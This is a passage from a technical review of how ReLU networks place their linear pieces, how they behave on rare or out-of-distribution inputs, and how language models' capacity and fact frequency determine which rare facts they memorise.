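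Joyce and Verschelde also tried a target that was too difficult for their networks, with oscillations that become infinitely fast in places. The networks produced clusters of tiny regions near the centre and very uneven regions near the edges. A network can therefore put detail in the wrong places even when the data is evenly spread.

In *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, Gaines and Bi (2026) compared classification and regression by mapping which regions touch one another in two image classifiers and a network that predicts Californian house prices. For the classifiers, they mapped only the last few layers, which took 5 or 10 numbers as input. They proved that regions in a d-dimensional input space have at most 2d neighbours on average. The regions that contained training data tended to have more than 2d.

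This doesn't necessarily mean that training put extra detail there. A data point is more likely to fall in a large region than in a small one, and large regions tend to have more sides. When random lines divide a plane, for example, the cells average four sides, but the cell containing a randomly chosen point averages about 4.9.

Gaines and Bi also checked which regions extend to infinity. In both classifiers, regions containing training data extended to infinity more often than regions in general. In the house-price network, they did so less often. Gaines and Bi suggest that classifiers may concentrate their complexity between the classes and leave much of the data in the outer regions, while regression networks have to fit the data points themselves. They did not test this explanation.

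### Average complexity, slope and robustness

*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, by Patel and Montúfar, offers a partial theory of the late fall in complexity. They show that local complexity, averaged over the data and over the noise that their definition adds to the biases, is approximately

Σ E[ ‖∇zᵢ(x)‖ · ρᵢ(zᵢ(x)) · aᵢ(x) ],

summed over all units i, where E is an average over the inputs and the noise. zᵢ(x) is the weighted sum that enters unit i, and the unit's kink lies where this sum equals a threshold set by its bias. ρᵢ is the probability density of the noisy threshold. The last factor, aᵢ(x), is 1 if the unit can affect the network's output at x and 0 if later units block it. A unit therefore contributes most when its input is close to the threshold and changes quickly.

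Patel and Montúfar use this formula to connect local complexity with three other properties.

**Feature rank.** The local rank of a layer is the number of independent ways its values can change when the input changes slightly, averaged over the data. For example, a layer that responds to only three features of a 784-pixel image has a local rank of at most 3. If no unit's slope is too steep, low local rank in every layer implies low local complexity. Conversely, low local complexity puts an upper bound on the local rank.

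**Total variation** is the average steepness of the network's output over the data. Apart from some correction terms, it is at most a constant times the local complexity. The constant grows with how much the later layers can amplify a change. If that amplification is limited, low local complexity keeps the output fairly flat on average.

**Robustness.** Consider a network with one input that assigns the class by the sign of its output. Suppose its output at some point is greater than γ, and the data density is at least c everywhere within a distance ε of that point. If the total variation is at most cγ, changing the input by less than ε cannot change the predicted class. To change the class, the output would have to fall by more than γ within that distance, which alone would push the total variation above cγ.

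The robustness result depends strongly on density. In the two-stretch example with γ = 1, the theorem guarantees protection for an input well inside the common half if the total variation is at most 0.9999. For an input well inside the rare half, the total variation must be at most 0.0001. A network can therefore become flat on average without this guarantee for rare inputs, though it might still be flat there.

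Patel and Montúfar also show that small weights limit local complexity, which may help explain why it falls during long training with weight decay. They note that this bound doesn't use the data distribution, so it can't show where the kinks go. In their MNIST experiment, local complexity and total variation fell together late in training while robustness increased. In other settings the relationship was more complicated.

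Another of their experiments was a regression task, predicting one set of Gaussian (bell-curve) variables from another. Local complexity again fell suddenly late in training. This fits the contrast with classification, because a regression network has to bend only as much as the function it is fitting. The best prediction of one jointly Gaussian variable from another is a linear function, which needs no kinks.

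### The same data with different training goals

Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, found large differences in the number of kinks that networks trained on the same images have around those images. This suggests that input density alone does not determine where a network bends. They trained the same network design with labels and with several self-supervised methods, which use no labels and teach the network to give similar internal representations to two altered copies of the same image. One of these methods, SimCLR, also pushes the representations of different images apart, while another, SimSiam, does not.

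The researchers then counted the regions in a plane through three images from different classes. FashionMNIST is a collection of small pictures of clothing.

| Training method | Regions, MNIST | Accuracy, MNIST | Regions, FashionMNIST | Accuracy, FashionMNIST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier with labels | 12,817 | 88.0% | 78,178 | 80.1% |
| SimCLR | 4,297 | 83.5% | 8,080 | 75.7% |
| SimSiam | 3,653 | 79.2% | 10,731 | 75.2% |

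The self-supervised networks in the table had far fewer regions but were also less accurate, so a comparison at equal accuracy is fairer. Another method that uses labels needed about 7,200 regions to reach 83.7% accuracy on MNIST, well above SimCLR's 4,297. So the training goal affects the number of regions even when the data and accuracy are about the same.

Having few regions can also be a sign of failure. When Muthivhi and van Zyl removed a part of SimSiam that stops it from giving every image the same representation, the number of regions fell to about 5% of its starting value within 150 steps.

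Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, studied the slope of a classifier at each training example. They call a dataset sparse for a type of network if the network can change its loss on any one example without affecting the others. They prove that if the slope and offset at each example are bounded, the lowest training loss comes from a function that varies, at each example, only along that example's direction. For an image, brightening the whole picture changes the scores, but a small change at right angles to the image, such as brightening some pixels and darkening others to balance, does not.

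At this optimum, an example's slopes depend only on its label and its length as a vector, not on how many similar examples there are. Giving common examples more weight wouldn't change the result either, because there is no trade-off between examples. The sparsity assumption removes the competition that the first premise depends on.

In experiments, the slopes came closer to this pattern as networks grew larger and moved away from it as the training set included more altered copies of its images. Large networks trained on few examples may therefore treat rare training examples much like common ones, at least in this respect. But the theorem covers only the training examples, so it doesn't show how the network treats new inputs of the same rare kind.

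### Data on curved surfaces

Real images occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. Tiwari and Konidaris (2023), in *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning*, study data on a manifold, which is a smooth curve or surface inside a larger space. They prove that, for networks with random weights, the density of region boundaries on the manifold depends on the manifold's own dimension and shape. To test this, they placed a circle in spaces of increasing dimension and trained networks of 26 units to fit a wave around it. The number of regions along the circle stayed roughly proportional to the number of units, regardless of the input dimension.

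Another experiment used a network trained on faces from works of art, with random labels. An image generator produced a sequence of 100 faces that gradually changed from one face to another. For comparison, the first and last faces were blended pixel by pixel, which gives images that mostly don't look like real faces. The density of regions was significantly lower along the generated sequence than along the blend.

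Tiwari and Konidaris see this as a chance to use networks more efficiently, since concentrating the regions on realistic images might let a network of the same size fit more complicated functions. But Humayun and colleagues associate low complexity around the data with robustness. Both views can be right for different tasks. Extra kinks inside broad classes do little for a classifier, but a network that has to predict a rapidly changing quantity from a face might need them.

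Random labels leave no broad classes for the function to be flat across, so that explanation doesn't account for the low density in this experiment. The shape of the manifold may contribute, since in their theory it affects the number of regions even before training, when the weights are random.

### The missing experiment

These studies show that kinks often lie near the decision boundary in classifiers and where the target curves in regression. They don't isolate the effect of input frequency. Most compare points near the data with points away from it, but a point away from the data may be an impossible image rather than a rare one. Common and rare inputs may also differ in how much the target curves around them.

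Of these studies, *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks* (Ji, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to the comparison needed for the third and fourth premises. It tries to use the density of training images around a test image to predict whether a network will get that image wrong. Counting the training images in the same linear region as the test image doesn't work, because most regions contain none. In Joyce and Verschelde's experiments with three layers of 32 units, about 3,200 of 10,000 MNIST test images shared a region with a training image, compared with about 7 in 10,000 for CIFAR-10.

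Ji and colleagues therefore included training images from other regions, giving more weight to those that activated similar units in the last ReLU layer. They derived an upper bound on the error, and this bound is higher when nearby training images are few or have large errors. Discarding the test images with the highest bounds raised accuracy on the rest by up to 20 percentage points, averaged over different cut-offs.

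The bound was about as good at detecting ordinary mistakes as simple measures of the network's uncertainty, and slightly worse than a measure based on the spread of its predicted probabilities. It was better than those measures at detecting images from a different dataset. These results link low density with error, but they don't show that a shortage of kinks causes the errors. Ji and colleagues measured density in the network's internal representation. They didn't measure local complexity or control for how much the target bends.

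A direct test would group held-out inputs by how often their kind appears in training and measure local complexity and error in each group. The target function would have to bend equally in every group. With a one-dimensional input, researchers could divide the line into stretches sampled at different frequencies and give each stretch a different curve with the same total bending. The curves shouldn't be copies of one another, because a deep network could fit copies by folding the input. Each stretch should be the rare one in some runs, so that the starting positions of the kinks don't consistently favour one frequency.

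If training finds the best placement, a stretch where inputs are 10,000 times as frequent as in a rare stretch should have about 6.3 times as many kinks per unit length, and the RMS error in the rare stretch should be about 40 times as large. If the kinks stay evenly spread and the network has enough data and training to fit their slopes, both ratios should be close to 1. The researchers should also measure absolute deviation, which Gamba and colleagues found closely followed test error as they widened networks already large enough to fit the training data.

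A larger error in the rare stretch could have several causes, so the experiment would need variations. If the difference shrinks in a wider network, limited capacity is a likely cause. If it shrinks with longer training, the network was probably still learning the rare stretch. To rule out a shortage of data, the researchers could use equally many examples from every stretch and multiply the loss on the rare stretch by a small number, so that it counts for little in the average loss even though the network has plenty of examples of it.

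With photographs, nobody knows how much the target function bends. Researchers could instead train several copies of a network, each with most pictures of one kind removed from its training set, such as night street scenes for one copy and snow scenes for another. A test picture of a street at night would then be rare for one copy and common for the others, while its correct answer stayed the same. For a classifier, they would also have to compare pictures at similar distances from the decision boundary, because kinks tend to gather there anyway.

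## What a network does where it has seen little data

According to the fourth premise, a network behaves crudely where it has few pieces. But an input can have little data around it in several ways, and the network's behaviour depends on which one applies.

### Four kinds of unfamiliar place

Picture a map on which every training example is a house. There are two crowded towns with empty country between them, and someone has pulled a rope tight around all the houses. Mathematicians call the area inside the rope, including the empty country, the convex hull of the data. A new input is a new house, which could stand

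- in a large park inside one of the towns, with a few houses nearby and many more on every side (a thin patch);
- halfway between the towns, with no houses for miles but a town on either side (a gap);
- fifty miles north of both towns, with every house far to the south (beyond the data);
- just outside the rope, perhaps a metre from the last house in a crowded street (outside the convex hull).

Every point beyond the data in this sense is also outside the hull, but a point outside the hull can be very close to the data.

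The size of the training set also affects whether an input lies in a thin patch or beyond the data. In the two-stretch example, the input 1.5 lies in a thin patch if the training set is large enough to include examples from the rare half. Otherwise, it lies beyond the data.

### Why almost every image is outside the hull

In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021), Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun define interpolation as predicting on an input inside the convex hull of the training set, and extrapolation as predicting on an input outside it. They argue that with more than about 100 dimensions, a new input almost never lies in the hull.

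A point is outside the convex hull of the training data if it is more extreme than every training example in any direction. High-dimensional space has so many directions that this is nearly always true of a new image in at least one of them, so the image falls outside the hull. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, Balestriero and colleagues quote a theorem that enclosing a new point takes roughly 2^(d/2)/d examples, which is about 11 trillion for 100 dimensions.

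The same happens with real images. Balestriero and colleagues passed CIFAR images through a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet and kept a few of its 512 internal dimensions, chosen at random. With 10 dimensions, 92% of the test images lay in the hull of the training images. With 20 dimensions, 21% did, and with 30, none did.

Being outside the hull is therefore very weak evidence that an input is rare. Nearly all ordinary test images are outside it, and a point in the middle of a gap in the training data is inside it despite having no data nearby. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the hull is a poor guide to how well a network will perform.

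The hull also depends on how we describe the data. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) points out that even in two dimensions, every example can lie outside the hull of the others if they all lie along a curved boundary. On a circle, a new point is outside the hull even when it has close neighbours on both sides. If we describe each point by its angle, the new point lies between its neighbours, so predicting its output counts as interpolation.

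*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) did something similar with image classifiers. A second network compressed the 128 numbers in a classifier's last hidden layer into a few numbers and reconstructed the original 128 from them. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, eight numbers or even four were enough to keep the classifier's accuracy, and most test images lay inside the hull in this compressed space. But closeness to training examples predicted accuracy better than being inside the hull did. *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (Kazanskii and Kasianov, 2025) found that discarding predictions for images in low-density parts of the network's internal representation made image classifiers more accurate. Both results agree with the link Ji and colleagues found between low density and error.

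### Straight lines beyond the data

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, trained ReLU networks on various curves and followed their outputs along straight lines from the origin. Almost as soon as a line left the training data, the output became nearly linear, with a linear fit explaining more than 99% of the variation every time.

Along any ray, a ReLU network eventually becomes linear, because it has finitely many kinks and the ray must pass the last of them. Xu and colleagues also prove how quickly this happens for a very wide network with one hidden layer in the kernel regime, where the kinks barely move during training. The slope at distance t along the ray differs from its final value by at most a constant divided by t.

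Suppose a network is trained on x² only up to x = 1, and beyond that point it continues in a straight line with a slope of 2, the slope of the curve at x = 1. Its error there is (x − 1)², which is 1 at x = 2 and 100 at x = 11. In the experiments, networks failed this way on quadratic, cosine and square-root targets.

Linear targets were easier to extrapolate, but only with suitable training data. Xu and colleagues prove that a network in the kernel regime learns a linear function everywhere if it has enough examples and they cover every direction from the origin. Errors beyond the training data were much larger when some input variables were always positive in training or one never varied.

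More data would help with these failures, but more units would not, because a shortage of pieces isn't the cause. The theorem covers even infinitely wide networks, which have unlimited kinks but no examples to determine where those kinks should go.

Smooth activations don't necessarily prevent the problem. Rocha and colleagues found that a GELU network diverged from its target on both sides. A single GELU unit rises steadily on one side and flattens to zero on the other, so the network presumably diverged on both because it contained units facing each way.

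Layer normalisation, a step common in transformers, makes a bigger difference. It shifts and rescales the numbers in a layer to a standard mean and spread for each input, so making a large input ten times larger barely changes the result. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove that with one such step anywhere in a very wide network, the expected output after training stays bounded however far the input is from the data. They also trained small networks on a sine wave, a straight line and a quadratic. Outside the range of the data, the output of networks without layer normalisation continued the trend at the edge of the data, while the output of networks with it soon levelled off.

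Levelling off is safer in some uses, such as Ziomek and colleagues' example of a network that sets the voltage to a robot arm, but it isn't always more accurate. When the target really is a straight line, the network without layer normalisation is more accurate because its output continues along the line.

### Confidence that grows with distance

A classifier computes a score for each class, then uses the softmax function to convert the scores into probabilities that depend on the differences between them. On the last linear region along a ray, each score changes at a constant rate, so the leading class's lead over the others keeps growing. With two classes and a lead that grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, the leading class has a probability of 73% at distance 2, 99.3% at distance 10 and 99.995% at distance 20.

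Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) that a ReLU network becomes highly confident far from its training data in almost every direction, provided no two classes have identical slopes in the last linear region. The class scores follow straight lines there, so the gaps between them grow with distance, and softmax turns large gaps into high confidence. They tested the result by multiplying random noise images by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident.

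| Training set | Mean confidence on its own test images | Mean confidence on blurred noise | Median factor needed for 99.9% confidence on raw noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 99.1% | 46.3% | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 98.0% | 72.0% | 28.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 82.5% | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 61.4% | 9.9 |

Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to images. But when Hein and colleagues clipped the scaled images to the permitted range, the networks were still over 95% confident on at least 98.7% of them.

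*Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) confirms the effect in simple settings. Every fully connected ReLU network in the paper gave extreme probabilities for inputs outside its two-dimensional training data, however many training examples it had. A Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data, gave probabilities around 50% for those inputs.

Changing the architecture can remove the guarantee of high confidence. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds a class whose probability comes to dominate far from the data. Overconfidence remains a problem, though. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) describes a widely used remedy, training the network to be unsure about noise, blended images or unrelated pictures, and proposes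 a new source of such examples.

### Drift towards the best constant guess

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found what looks like the opposite. As inputs became less like the training data, the networks' predictions moved towards a single constant answer. This answer was close to the best constant guess, the one that gives the lowest average training loss if the network ignores its input. For squared error, that is the average target value, and for a classifier, the frequency of each class in the training data.

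They tested this on eight datasets, including photographs, sketches, skin lesions and Amazon reviews, with both convolutional networks and transformers. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple model to tell it apart from the training data. The more easily the simple model could do this, the closer the main network's predictions tended to be to the best constant guess.

Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to signals weakening as they pass through the layers. A trained layer's weights respond strongly only to the few directions that training inputs use. Less of an unfamiliar input lies along those directions, so the layer passes on a weaker signal, and the next layer weakens it further. By the end, the output depends mostly on the biases, which are the same for every input. When the researchers replaced the signal in a late layer with zeros, the output was close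 to the best constant guess. *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) reports similar weakening in graph neural networks, which process items joined by links.

The training goal determines whether the drift is safe. Kang and colleagues set a task with a reward of 1 for naming the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class gives an average reward of −3.5, so the best constant policy is to abstain. A network trained to predict these rewards abstained more often as the images became noisier. An ordinary classifier never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct label in its training data.

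When classes are unbalanced, the best constant guess can be overconfident. If 9,999 of every 10,000 training patients had a blocked artery and one had giant cell myocarditis, the best constant guess would be a 99.99% probability of a blocked artery. A network whose prediction moved towards that guess on an unusual myocarditis patient would confidently give the wrong diagnosis.

The drift has other exceptions. Adversarial examples strengthened the signal in an MNIST network instead of weakening it. Blurring photographs produced the drift in a network that predicts age, but adding speckled noise moved its predictions away from the constant guess, towards higher ages. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

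### Size and direction

The growth in confidence and the drift are compatible because they result from different changes to the input. The strength of the signal that reaches the last layer depends on the input's size and on how well its direction matches the weights. Multiplying an image by ten keeps its direction and, in a ReLU network without biases, makes every score ten times as large. Rotating a digit or redrawing a photograph as a sketch mainly changes the direction, and the signal often weakens.

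Hein and colleagues' results show both effects. All four networks were less confident on blurred noise than on their own test images, which is consistent with the drift, but their confidence became almost total once raw noise was large enough. Kang and colleagues' theory assumes inputs of limited size, so it doesn't cover inputs that grow without limit.

Straight-line behaviour and growing confidence therefore matter most in networks without layer normalisation whose inputs have no natural maximum, such as a drug dose or a sensor reading. Drift is more likely with photographs and text, where unfamiliar inputs are usually different in kind rather than larger. All three accounts mainly concern inputs beyond the training data. In a thin patch, the few examples keep the function near the right values, at least at those points. In a gap, the function has to join up with the data on both sides.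 At a thin edge, a few noisy examples can make it irregular.

### New combinations of common parts

A rare input may be a new combination of common parts, such as a camel on a city street. A network that handles camels and streets well might also handle the combination well, without relying on the few examples near it. If so, the density of training examples around the whole input is the wrong thing to measure.

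Suppose the target is x₁² + x₂², with both inputs between 0 and 1, and the training data cover the whole square except the corner where both are above ½. The data then include many large values of each input, but never of both together. If each hidden unit responds to only one of the inputs, every kink is a straight line across the whole square, so even the empty corner has plenty of well-placed kinks. The examples elsewhere determine both x₁² and x₂², so the network is about as accurate in the corner as in the rest of the square.

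This works because the target is a sum of separate parts, but nothing in the data forces the units to respond to only one input each. Units that respond to a mixture of x₁ and x₂ could fit the examples just as well and still be wrong in the corner. Xu and colleagues make this point with pictures in which camels appear only in deserts, so some combinations of features are missing and their guarantee no longer applies.

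Real networks seem to reuse common parts. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tested CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, on combinations of objects that were absent from its training data. The frequency of the individual objects in training predicted CLIP's performance on the new combinations, across models of different sizes and designs. CLIP therefore tends to do better on a new combination of common objects than on one that includes a rare object. The study covers only tangible objects, since actions and styles are harder to label.

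Weather forecasting may be another example. Earlier evaluations had found that AI models did poorly on record-breaking weather and severe tropical cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three recent models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two in operational use improved on a leading conventional forecast by a larger percentage near the cyclones than across the globe. Cyclones follow the same physics as ordinary weather, which could explain why training mostly on ordinary weather helps, but the study doesn't isolate that cause.

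### When the combination reverses the answer

Now suppose that two drugs each reduce a patient's risk of a complication from 10% to 6%, but taking both raises it to 30%. Many patients take one of the drugs, and one in 10,000 takes both. A network that adds up the separate effects computes

risk = 10 − 4a − 4b,

where a and b are 1 if the patient takes the drug and 0 otherwise. This is right for everyone except patients on both drugs, for whom it predicts 2%, the lowest risk of all.

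One more unit is enough to correct the error:

risk = 10 − 4a − 4b + 28 · ReLU(a + b − 1).

The new unit is on only for patients who take both drugs. It takes up little capacity, but all the evidence for the correction comes from the one in 10,000 patients who take both. An error of 28 points on those patients adds only as much to the average squared error as an error of 0.28 points on every patient. If the training set contains no such patients, adding the unit would not reduce the training error.

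Sharing causes the wrong prediction in this case. A network that drifted towards the average risk would predict between 6% and 10%, which is also too low but less misleading than 2%. Measuring how far these patients are from the data might not help either, since they differ from many common patients by a single drug. The same danger exists for the myocarditis patient.

The fourth premise can therefore fail in two ways. A network can be accurate where it has no data, because the parts of the input are familiar, and it can be badly wrong where it applies detailed structure learned elsewhere. How well that structure transfers depends on the target, and for some rare inputs, such as an obscure person's birthday, nothing learned elsewhere helps.

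### Resolution from symmetry

A network's designer can build in sharing rather than rely on training to produce it. For example, the designer can make the network equivariant under rotation, which means that rotating its input rotates its output in the same way. *Representation Gap* (Perera, dos Santos and colleagues, 2026) shows how much equivariance helps diffusion models, which generate new examples by removing noise step by step.

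They define the representation gap as the average squared distance from a real data point to the nearest point the model can generate. A diffusion model that minimises its training loss exactly can generate only its training examples. If an equivariant model does the same, it can generate every rotated copy of them as well. With n training examples, the gap shrinks in proportion to

1 / n^(2/d),

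where d is the number of dimensions in which the data vary, not counting those that the symmetry supplies.

The surface of a globe has two dimensions, so for an ordinary model the gap shrinks as 1/n. Spinning the globe on its axis moves each point along its line of latitude. An equivariant model, which has this symmetry built in, needs to learn only one dimension, from pole to pole, so its gap shrinks as 1/n². With 100 times as much data, the gap becomes 100 times smaller for the ordinary model and 10,000 times smaller for the equivariant one. Perera and colleagues trained both kinds of model on a sphere and found rates close to these.

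Their proof also shows how a single point fares. Near a point y, the average squared distance to the closest training example is proportional to

(n · p(y))^(−2/d).

If the density of training data is 10,000 times lower, the typical distance to the nearest training example is 100 times as large in two dimensions, but only 1.7 times as large in 18 dimensions, the estimated dimension of the CIFAR-10 data.

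With the symmetry built in, p(y) becomes the density of the whole line of latitude. Suppose most of the training examples come from the western half of the globe. The model copies each one around its line of latitude, so points in the east, where examples are rare, get the same resolution as points in the west. If examples are scarce near the poles instead, the symmetry doesn't help, because spinning the globe never changes a point's latitude.

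Perera and colleagues tested the effect of symmetry only on artificial shapes. For networks that predict an answer instead of generating examples, they prove an upper limit on the gap but not its exact size. Still, many image networks have such a symmetry. For example, the shared filters of a convolutional network help it recognise a familiar object in an unusual position.

Rocha and colleagues emphasise that built-in structure works only where the designer has chosen the right structure. The training data can then determine the answer even for very distant inputs. One test used a wave pattern that depended only on distance from the centre. With this exact rule built in, the training data determined the answer to 56.3% of the distant test questions. Groups of ordinary networks were confidently wrong on these questions, and measures based on distance from the data rated them the most uncertain.

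Imposing the wrong symmetry on a network does the same kind of harm as in the example of the two drugs. A 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, so a digit classifier that gives the same answer however the image is rotated can't tell them apart, no matter how many examples of each it is trained on.

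## Rare facts and rare classes when capacity runs short

A language model can't infer an obscure person's birthday from what it has learned about other people, so it has to store the date or guess it. Researchers can use facts like this to test the first three premises on language models. They can invent the facts, choose how often each one appears in training, and measure in bits how much the model has stored.

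### Bits per parameter

A birthday picked at random from 365 days carries about 8.5 bits of information (log₂ 365). Researchers measure a model's storage by training it on random facts until it stops improving, then adding up the bits it can reproduce. Dividing the total by the number of parameters gives the model's capacity in bits per parameter.

Allen-Zhu and Li made the classic estimate of about 2 bits per parameter in 2024, using invented biographies. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters could store about 235 million birthdays. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues point out in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) that the models needed 1,000 exposures to each fact to reach 2 bits per parameter, and that 100 exposures gave only 1 bit.

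In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) raised the estimate to about 3.6 bits for GPT-type models. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) found only 0.5 to 1 bit. They trained small transformers on 100,000 random strings of 100 bits, with the second string appearing half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. The models memorised the strings roughly in order of frequency, so the strings they had no room for were the rarest. The three estimates don't contradict one another, because they use different data and different tests of memorisation.

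All three treat storage as proportional to the number of parameters, which Basareh and colleagues dispute. They looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could perfectly learn a set of random facts, with sets of 45 to 49,920 facts. The required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. But the network also has a table with a row of numbers for every name, and this table grew with the dataset, so the result doesn't show that a whole network's storage grows exponentially with its parameter count. The models also saw each fact up to 40,000 times, far more often than a model would normally see a rare fact.

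Nguyen and colleagues found that models that had already memorised many strings needed fewer exposures to memorise new ones, which helps rare items. In the 12-layer models, a string ten times rarer than another needed only about a fifth as many exposures, so it took about twice as long to learn instead of ten times as long. This improvement stopped at a certain rarity, but it extended to rarer strings in larger models.

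### Biographies mixed with web text

In practice, a language model has to share its capacity between facts and ordinary text. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, invented people with random birth dates, birth cities, universities, majors and employers, and mixed their biographies with pages from the web. They trained Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on these mixtures. To test whether a model had learned a fact, they gave it the start of a sentence about one of these people and checked whether it completed the sentence correctly.

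When the share of biographies in the training text was fixed, the smallest models learned almost none of the facts. Above a certain model size, accuracy rose quickly to more than 60%, and this threshold was lower when biographies made up more of the text. Accuracy also rose sharply once the share passed a threshold. A model with 70 million parameters, trained on 320,000 biographies, scored 0.8% when they made up 25% of the text, 7% at 30% and 58% at 45%. Random guessing scores about 0.4%.

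A lack of repetition didn't cause the low scores. In every run in the next table, the same model saw each biography about 400 times, but with different amounts of web text in between.

| Share of biographies | Total training text, in tokens (pieces of words) | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 64 billion | 0.5% |
| 40% | 32 billion | 39.7% |
| 80% | 16 billion | 87.1% |

Gu and colleagues then extended training at the 20% share to 512 billion tokens, so the model trained on each biography about 3,000 times, but its accuracy stayed near zero. The model had enough capacity for the biographies, since it learned most of them at the 80% share, but at 20% it used that capacity for something else.

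The 320,000 people together make up 20% of the text, so each accounts for only one part in 1.6 million. The thresholds also appeared when the models had to calculate the slope of a line between two points. The training examples covered less than 5% of the possible slope problems, so a model couldn't have solved most test problems from memory.

The evidence is weaker for the largest models. Gu and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model on only 2 billion tokens, with 20,000 biographies, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model on only 1 billion tokens, with 10,000 biographies. Accuracy again jumped once biographies made up a certain share of the training data, but such short runs can't show whether the models had run out of capacity or needed more training.

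### When a fact is worth its bits

Gu and colleagues explain the thresholds by imagining a model that uses a limited number of bits to minimize its average loss. Such a model should put each bit where it lowers the loss most.

1. **A fact.** Suppose a fact takes H bits to store, and a share f of all the model's predictions depend on it. Without the fact, the model loses H bits on each of those predictions. Storing it therefore lowers the average loss by f × H, at a cost of H bits of capacity, so the saving per bit is f.
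2. **Web text.** The loss on web text falls as a power of the capacity M spent on it, as C + A/M^α. One more bit lowers this loss by αA/M^(α+1). If a share r of the training text consists of biographies, web text makes up the remaining 1 − r, so the saving in the average loss is (1 − r) · αA/M^(α+1).
3. **The comparison.** The model should store the fact only if

f > (1 − r) · αA / M^(α+1).

The size of the fact, H, cancels out. Storing a long fact reduces the loss more than storing a short one but takes proportionally more capacity, so only the fact's frequency, f, matters. Training for longer doesn't change f, which is why thousands of exposures can fail to help.

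The threshold frequency falls as the model grows because a larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text. Using another bit for web text then lowers the loss only slightly, so rarer facts become worth storing. Suppose one more bit used for web text lowers the average loss by 2 billionths of a bit. A fact that matters for one prediction in a billion is then not worth storing. If α = 0.283, as Gu and colleagues estimated for their web text, that reduction is about 19 times smaller in a model ten times as large, and the fact is easily worth storing.

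To test this, they mixed 10,000 biographies of widely varying frequency into web text and found the frequency below which models of different sizes failed to learn them. This threshold was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.15, close to the predicted 1.28. They also tested published Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on questions about people and things with Wikipedia pages, using page views as a rough measure of how often each appears in training text. Larger models again could answer questions about less popular subjects, although the effect of size differed between model families.

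### Two ways over the threshold

If a fact has to reach a minimum frequency, a trainer can raise its frequency without adding biographical text overall. Gu and colleagues tested two ways to do this.

The first was to throw away some of the biographies and repeat the rest more often. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies that made up 20% of its training text. When Gu and colleagues kept a random quarter of the biographies at the same overall share, accuracy rose to 23.5%. This score appears to count all 1.28 million people, which would mean the model learned nearly everyone they kept. Keeping 56% raised accuracy to 39.8%, but at 62.5% each person's frequency fell back below the threshold, and accuracy dropped to 1.2%.

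The second method kept everyone but added shorter versions of the facts. For real biographies from Wikipedia, Gu and colleagues wrote the name, birth date and occupation in a compact format, so each repetition took fewer tokens. They kept the total share of biographical text at 10%. When the compact versions amounted to 10% of the length of the original biographies, the model learned about four times as many facts, and at 30% it learned about 20 times as many. Its performance on other tasks stayed within the limits they had set.

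Discarding biographies improves the total by leaving some people out entirely. With safety-critical facts, someone would have to decide which ones to keep, and a random choice could discard the most important ones. Shortening the text avoids that choice, but works only when the important content fits in a few words.

### Sharp for one fact, gradual for a topic

A fact below the threshold gets no capacity, whereas a rare stretch still gets some pieces, though fewer, when the kinks are placed optimally. The first few pieces in any stretch remove most of the error there, so even a rare stretch should get some. By contrast, each bit used to store a random fact helps equally until the whole fact is stored. If one fact is 10,000 times as common as another, the best use of capacity is to store both, neither or only the common one.

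A collection of facts can still improve gradually, because its facts cross the threshold at different model sizes. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 language models for academic references on 24 topics and checked more than 8,900 of the answers against databases. For the 16 models in their main analysis, the quality of the references followed a smooth S-shaped curve,

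quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ),

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of academic works on the topic, and σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The letters α, β and γ stand for fitted constants. These two quantities explained 60% of the variation, and more within single model families. Smith and colleagues also derive a smooth curve from a sharp threshold for each fact, so their results don't rule out the account by Gu and colleagues.

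Real training doesn't match either theory exactly. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked which facts language models gained and lost between checkpoints. The models learned some facts that had appeared only one to ten times in the interval and forgot some that had appeared more than a thousand times. Frequency therefore strongly affects whether a model learns and retains a fact, but doesn't fully determine it.

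### Features that share dimensions

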